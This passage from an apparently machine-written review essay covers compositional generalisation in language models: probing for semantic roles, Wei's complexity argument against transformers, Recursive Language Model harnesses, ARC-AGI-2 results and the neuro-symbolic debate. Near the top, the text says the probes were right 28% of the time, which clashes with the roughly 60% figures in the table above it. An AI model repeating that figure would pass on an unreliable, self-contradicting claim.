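| Probe, pairs of nouns seen in training | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Probe, new pair of nouns | 59.4 | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| Probe on a random slice of the vector, new pair | 71.3 | 61.3 | 57.5 |

The probes read the end of the sentence in the second row and the noun itself in the last two. With a new pair of nouns at the end of the sentence, the probes were right 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to how they set up the probe.

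The difference between the second and third rows recalls Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about features like "John-agent". A probe trained on the roles of doctors and nurses, and of teachers and students, transferred poorly to drivers and passengers. If the models had a single direction for "agent", as in Smolensky's scheme, the probe should have transferred much better. But there were only three pairs of nouns, so each probe learned from just two and may have picked up something peculiar to those words. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly, so it must have some reliable way of working out the roles in these sentences, even if the probe couldn't find it.

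One of the worked examples suggests that the model's answers depend partly on the words. For "The doctor treated the lawyer", the model gave "doctor" a probability of 99%. For "The lawyer treated the doctor", it gave "lawyer" 91% and "doctor" 8%. Both answers are correct, but the model gave the correct answer a lower probability when the event was less plausible. A rule that assigns roles by syntax alone would give both answers the same probability.

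Larger networks can also organise what they learn differently from smaller ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined models with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters and concluded that they learn about roles through ordinary pretraining. Disabling the neurons linked to agents made performance worse in the smaller models but better in the larger ones, so a mechanism found in a small model may work differently in a bigger one.

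### From having the information to using it

A built-in rule applies every time the network runs, but a network might learn a mechanism and still not use it to decide the answer. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, looked for this gap by testing both the outputs and the internals of the same models. Their test questions covered how adjectives and nouns combine. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, and a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not.

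Dhar and colleagues could read information relevant to the answers from the activations of all the models, at every size and after instruction tuning. But on the coat questions, Gemma 2 scored 77% with 2 billion parameters and only 45% with 9 billion, and Llama 2 fell from 67% with 7 billion to 46% with 13 billion. Some scores also fell sharply after instruction tuning. The researchers point out that their method shows only that the information is present, and that they would need to swap activations to learn whether the models use it.

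A mechanism that passes the swapping test may still fail on harder material. Feng and Steinhardt found binding tags in the LLaMA family, yet a LLaMA model scored 0% on SLOG's deepest centre embeddings. Binding two people to two countries requires only one link per person, but in "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased", the horse is the agent of one event and the patient of another, and the model has to keep track of the unfinished first clause while it works out the second. None of the experiments on tags or variables tested whether the mechanism works when one structure is nested inside another.

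## Whether unbounded composition has to be supplied as rules

The most ambitious theoretical argument against plain transformers also concerns deep nesting. Wei (2026) published *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* in July 2026, the same month as his SLOG parser with directed types. He argues that no transformer can learn to interpret sentences with arbitrarily deep nesting, however much data it trains on. If he is right, parsers with built-in grammar do well because people gave them the part that a transformer cannot learn.

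### Evaluating a nested sentence

In Wei's definition, a language has a finite set of meanings and a finite set of operations on them. A system generalises structurally if it correctly evaluates every expression that the operations can build, at any depth.

His example is a fragment of English built from "true", "false", "both … and …", "either … or …" and "it is not the case that …". One of its sentences is

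either both true and it is not the case that false or false

To find its value, we have to start from the inside:

1. "It is not the case that false" is true.
2. "Both true and true" is true.
3. "Either true or false" is true.

Each step needs the result of the step before. If we change the innermost "false" to "true", all three results become false, so one deeply nested word can decide whether the whole sentence is true. Sentences can have any number of such steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in a row before it answers.

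Complexity theorists classify problems by how many successive steps they take on a machine that can do many operations in parallel. The class TC0 contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input length, using very wide layers whose units can count. A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The class NC1 allows the circuit a fixed number of extra layers each time the input doubles in length. In 1987 Buss proved that evaluating nested true/false formulas is one of the hardest problems in NC1. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as theorists usually assume, no transformer that answers without intermediate steps can evaluate all such formulas.

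A transformer can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it one more pass through its layers for every word it writes. With weights set by hand, a transformer that does this can simulate any computer. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied what such a transformer can learn. Their idealised learner receives every correct worked solution up to some length and chooses a simple transformer that fits them all. The researchers then ask whether that transformer stays correct on longer problems.

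They prove that with a fixed set of symbols and a standard way of marking positions, the learner is guaranteed to extend its solutions to longer inputs only for problems in TC0. For any problem outside TC0, there is some schedule of training and test lengths on which the learner keeps failing, however long the training examples become. Wei explains the bound by how little information the written steps can pass on. A transformer of this kind uses the steps by counting symbols, and the counts carry only a small multiple of the number of bits needed to write down the text's length. With so few bits, a wide circuit can check all the possibilities at once, without any written steps.

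Wei combines the two results to argue that a transformer cannot learn the general rule for evaluating nested sentences, because that task is outside TC0 and a transformer can reliably extend only solutions inside it. The model may still agree with the rule at every tested depth. Wei calls this agreement a "mirage" and thinks more data or a larger model only changes the depth at which it ends. He cites a finding that T5, trained on extra nested examples, learned to parse chains of phrases only up to the depth of those examples.

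### What the parsers did not have to learn

In Montague's equation, the F side determines which expressions combine and the G side determines what the result means. AM-Parser's network learns the F side, and its hand-designed algebra carries out the G side. Wei places the evaluation of nested formulas on the G side, so in his view people had already solved the hard half of the problem for AM-Parser. He compares SLOG to an exam in which one student already has half the answers. If he is right, the higher scores of parsers with a grammar show only that they had less to learn.

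At the extreme, a programmer could write every rule into a compiler, a program that translates one formal language into another. The compiler would meet Wei's definition perfectly with no training examples, but nobody would say it had learned to generalise.

This is a fair warning about SLOG scores, including those of Wei's own parser. But it is not clear that the half people supplied is the harder one on SLOG. Wei's definition requires a finite set of meanings, such as true and false, whereas SLOG's meanings are logical forms, and a grammar can produce an unlimited number of them. Writing a logical form also differs from finding a truth value, because once a system knows which noun is the agent of which verb, it can write that relation down without first computing the value of anything else. Most of the difficulty would then be in working out which words belong together, which is the F side.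 Wei has not worked out how hard the F side is, and he lists as an open question which of SLOG's categories are hard in the sense of his proof.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The proof applies only if nesting depth is unlimited, and SLOG's nesting stops at 12 levels. With a maximum depth, a network needs only a fixed number of successive steps, roughly one per level, so the proof's limit no longer applies. Wei accepts that a function in TC0 can get a perfect score on any finite test. The theorem therefore can't explain why T5 and LLaMA scored zero on SLOG's deepest centre embeddings. It also can't explain why they did badly on modified subjects, which are no more deeply nested than the training sentences, or why a simpler notation removed most of those errors.

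Wei replies that a rule of grammar has no depth limit, so there is no reason to stop at a depth of 12 instead of 13. SLOG is also meant to test knowledge of the grammar without simulating the limits of human performance. But Wei also notes that natural language rarely nests more than five levels deep, and that a person without pen and paper would fail to meet his definition too. A proof that transformers fail to meet it therefore doesn't show that they fall short of people.

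The proof assumes that NC1 is larger than TC0, which most theorists expect but nobody has proved. It also assumes an idealised learner, which differs from the training procedure that developers use. Kraus and colleagues prove only that some schedule of test lengths defeats this learner. A transformer that always coped with problems ten times longer than its training examples, but not with problems a million times longer, would be consistent with the theorem.

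The limit can even disappear if the model writes its steps differently. Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that are hard for transformers to extend to longer texts. One is copying a string with many repeated symbols, such as 0 1 0 1 1, because the model has to track which 1 it has just copied. They solve this by giving each symbol its own signpost, as in 0a 1b 0c 1d 1e. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. For this they have the model record changes instead of values. If a cell's record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the model can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1.

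With these two devices and an unlimited supply of markers, they prove that a transformer can learn, in the same idealised sense, to simulate any computer program. Wei objects that an unlimited set of symbols gives up the idea of infinite use of finite means. Kraus and colleagues answer the practical version of this objection by noting that every real transformer has a maximum text length, and that half as many markers as that length are enough.

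Kraus and colleagues also trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. One task was parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. For 1101, the model wrote "even, odd, even, odd", one more word than there are 1s, and the last word gave the answer. In this format it stayed accurate at twice the training length, while a model that wrote its steps in a more obvious way failed. Signposts markedly improved the evaluation of true/false formulas at the longer lengths. These results are somewhat optimistic because the paper reports only the best three runs for each format, chosen on data that included longer problems. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

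Wei suggests that a network might also get around the limit by repeating a computation many times internally, without writing out intermediate steps. The theorem does not cover such networks, though he warns that training may still favour shortcuts. His earlier system, which learned a local update and applied it repeatedly, succeeded on SLOG's nesting categories.

### Moving the composition into a program

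A model can also write a program and let a computer run it. For Wei's fragment of English, this would be enough (with "it is not the case that" shortened to "not"):

```python
def value(words):
    first = next(words)
    if first == "true":  return True
    if first == "false": return False
    if first == "not":   return not value(words)
    left = value(words)
    next(words)          # skip "and" or "or"
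    right = value(words)
    return (left and right) if first == "both" else (left or right)
```

The function calls itself on each part of the sentence, so the same nine lines work at any depth that the computer's memory allows. The computer does the evaluating, so the model's work does not grow with the sentence, and neither theorem limits this method. The program is a compiler of the kind Wei describes, except that a network with no built-in grammar can write it.

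Most tasks can't be done entirely by code. Suppose a file contains 10,000 questions and we want to know how many are about a place. Code cannot reliably judge what a question is about, and a language model becomes less reliable when it has to read the whole file at once. In a Recursive Language Model, or RLM, the harness keeps the file outside the prompt, and the model writes code that can read parts of the file and call a language model on each part. The code could split the questions into batches of 50, use a separate call to label the questions in each batch, and count the labels. Counting satisfies the homomorphism equation, since the count for two batches combined is the sum of their counts. A file ten times as long needs ten times as many calls but the same program.

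Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether this helps a model generalise. They argue that each call can receive a short, familiar prompt even when the whole task is new. In November 2026 they reported using reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, then testing it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the training texts had up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the test texts had 2 to 4 million.

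Without a harness, the model often did better than the RLM on the short tasks, but its gains mostly did not carry over to the long ones. The RLM learned more slowly, and its scores on the short and long tasks rose together. Some of the long texts exceeded the plain model's normal context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once, so Zhang and colleagues had to extend the window, which may have added to the model's difficulties.

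In another test, the model could write code but could not call a language model from it. This setup generalised well on tasks that code alone could solve, such as following links in a graph. It had trouble with tasks that required reading and judging many separate items, and the RLM did best on those. So the program supplied the repetition, but the results also depended on a network that could handle each item.

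Transfer between subjects worked in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to find texts with a similar writing style and tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. In two other experiments, it went from classifying questions to classifying spam, and from opinions on Twitter to errors in transcripts of language models. The RLM transferred best in all three experiments, in which the way of splitting up the task stayed the same.

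When the split also had to change, the benefit was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues assembled eight harder benchmarks, including long legal and financial documents, which did not directly share a way of splitting the task with the six training tasks. The table shows the average scores of the 30-billion-parameter model and a newer one with 27 billion parameters:

| System | Qwen3, 30 billion | Qwen3.8, 27 billion |
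|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM after imitating worked solutions to synthetic tasks | Not reported | 58.5 |

The harness alone made the older model worse but helped the newer one a great deal, which suggests that a model must already be fairly capable before it can organise its own work in this way. For the newer model, learning from the short tasks added only 2.4 points.

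The last row is the paper's main result, a gain of 12.4 points, or 26.9%, over the untrained RLM. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and had it work out a program that could solve them. Claude then built artificial tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Models received the program as a hint and produced about 8,000 worked solutions for the 27-billion-parameter model to imitate. After this training, it split its work across several calls in 97% of tasks, up from 43%, and used about half as many tokens. Its score rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on one benchmark of long documents but hardly changed on a search benchmark, from 64.8 to 64.9.

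Here, the training data supplied the structure, as they did in Lake and Baroni's meta-learning. The network did not work out for itself how to split each kind of task, and its designers knew the eight kinds they would test. The experiment shows that a network can learn such methods from examples with little training and apply them to new content. It gives less reason to expect the network to invent the method for a ninth kind.

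Learned methods can also become parts of larger ones. Zhang and colleagues joined four tasks into a chain, in which the model had to solve each one to see the next. They chose tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time on their own, so it would complete about 90% of chains (0.975⁴) if chaining made the tasks no harder. It completed 55.2%. When the prompt suggested handing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, this fell to 47.2%. The model could already nest calls in this way, but doing so helped only after it had trained on examples, when it completed 77.5% of chains.

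### Hand-written patterns and ARC-AGI-2

Designers have tried both hand-written rules and general models on the ARC-AGI-2 test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. The rules often combine several steps, such as finding the enclosed shapes, recolouring them and moving them.

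Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, built a system around 22 hand-chosen patterns of this kind:

1. A program, with some help from a language model, divides each grid into objects and records their colour, size, position and holes.
2. A language model suggests which of the 22 patterns might explain each example.
3. The system keeps the suggestions that recur across the examples and pass its checks.
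4. The language model Grok-4 receives these as hints and draws the final grid several times, and a vote over the cells decides the answer.

The rules in Das and colleagues' system are much looser than a parser's, because the network still draws the answer and need not follow the hints. The system, published in April 2026 with results from November 2025, solved 24.4% of the public evaluation puzzles, while Grok-4 alone solved 16.0%. Removing the hints but keeping the vote lowered the score to 17.5%, so the patterns contributed. But ARC Lang Solver, which proposes and revises rules in ordinary language and has no fixed patterns, scored 26.6% in the same comparison. The two systems solved partly different puzzles, so a classifier that chose between their answers reached 30.8%. Many of the puzzles that remained unsolved needed patterns outside the list of 22.

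General models have since gone far beyond these scores. ARC Prize's *Results*, the benchmark organisers' own table, gives the following for 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | August | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% |

These scores and those of Das and colleagues may come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little, but this gap is more than 60 points. Das and colleagues also compare their system with a human score of 100%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that figure means at least two people solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average participant solved 53% or less.

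Systems that must run offline on limited hardware have improved too. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. One entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, ahead of Das and colleagues' combined system.

Programs written by a model have replaced the fixed patterns, as one strong competition system also shows. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used several copies of an open model with 176 billion parameters. The copies write programs that transform the grids, test them, and pass the results to another copy for revision. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this to many design and training choices together, so we cannot credit program-writing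 alone.

### Who can claim the tool-using models

Marcus sees systems that combine neural networks with code as a vindication of neuro-symbolic AI. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that the AI industry tried for decades to suppress the idea and then proved it right by accident. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 do better when they can run Python, which is a symbolic system. In a July 2026 post on X, Marcus denied that he saw the labs' use of harnesses as a failure, and pointed to an earlier newsletter where he had called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest advance since the language model. Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* makes the academic case against the view that scaling is all AI needs, citing large models' continuing problems with reliable symbolic reasoning.

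Sutton still opposes built-in knowledge, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But a Python interpreter differs from a grammar because nobody designed it for the task, and it contains no nouns, verbs, agents or patients. The network learned to program from text and writes the code itself. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* objected that if giving a model Python counts as a win for Marcus, the large AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

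The charge that Marcus has lowered his standard is not entirely fair, since he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many and that nobody needed to abandon it. The two sides disagree less about how these systems work than about which part deserves the credit, so it helps to separate what people wrote from what the network supplied:

| System | What people wrote | What the network supplied |
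|---|---|---|
| Wei's directed parser | 26 word types and 37 rules for combining them | The type of each word |
| Das and colleagues' puzzle solver | 22 patterns, and a procedure for finding objects | The choice of patterns, and the final grid |
| Recursive Language Model | A general way to run code and call a model | The program, and the answer for each piece |

The last row supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The part of the system that behaves the same way at every length runs explicit rules on symbols, while the network on its own failed to extend to greater lengths. Marcus is also right that such systems are hybrids. The argument for building in an algebra of roles gets much less support, because its main promise was to save data and parameters. A model that writes good programs has read an enormous amount of text and code, and nobody gave the RLM rules about the content of any task.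 Sutton's lesson fits that part of the evidence better, since the general method has overtaken the 22 patterns.

The surrounding software can still matter a great deal when it contains no rules about the task. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out how to play unfamiliar games, Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, an improvement that came from better memory rather than built-in algebra.

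Code also helps only with the parts of a problem that someone can state as a procedure. The true/false sentences follow five rules that anyone can write down, but Wei doubts that people can do the same for a whole natural language. In COGS and SLOG, it is a general rule that a modified noun can move freely from object to subject, but even in English the resulting sentences sound more natural with some verbs than with others. Japanese, Korean and Turkish put modifiers before the noun, so the pattern in these tests does not apply to them directly. A language model that wrote its own parser would face the same difficulty as a linguist and would have to leave some decisions to a network.
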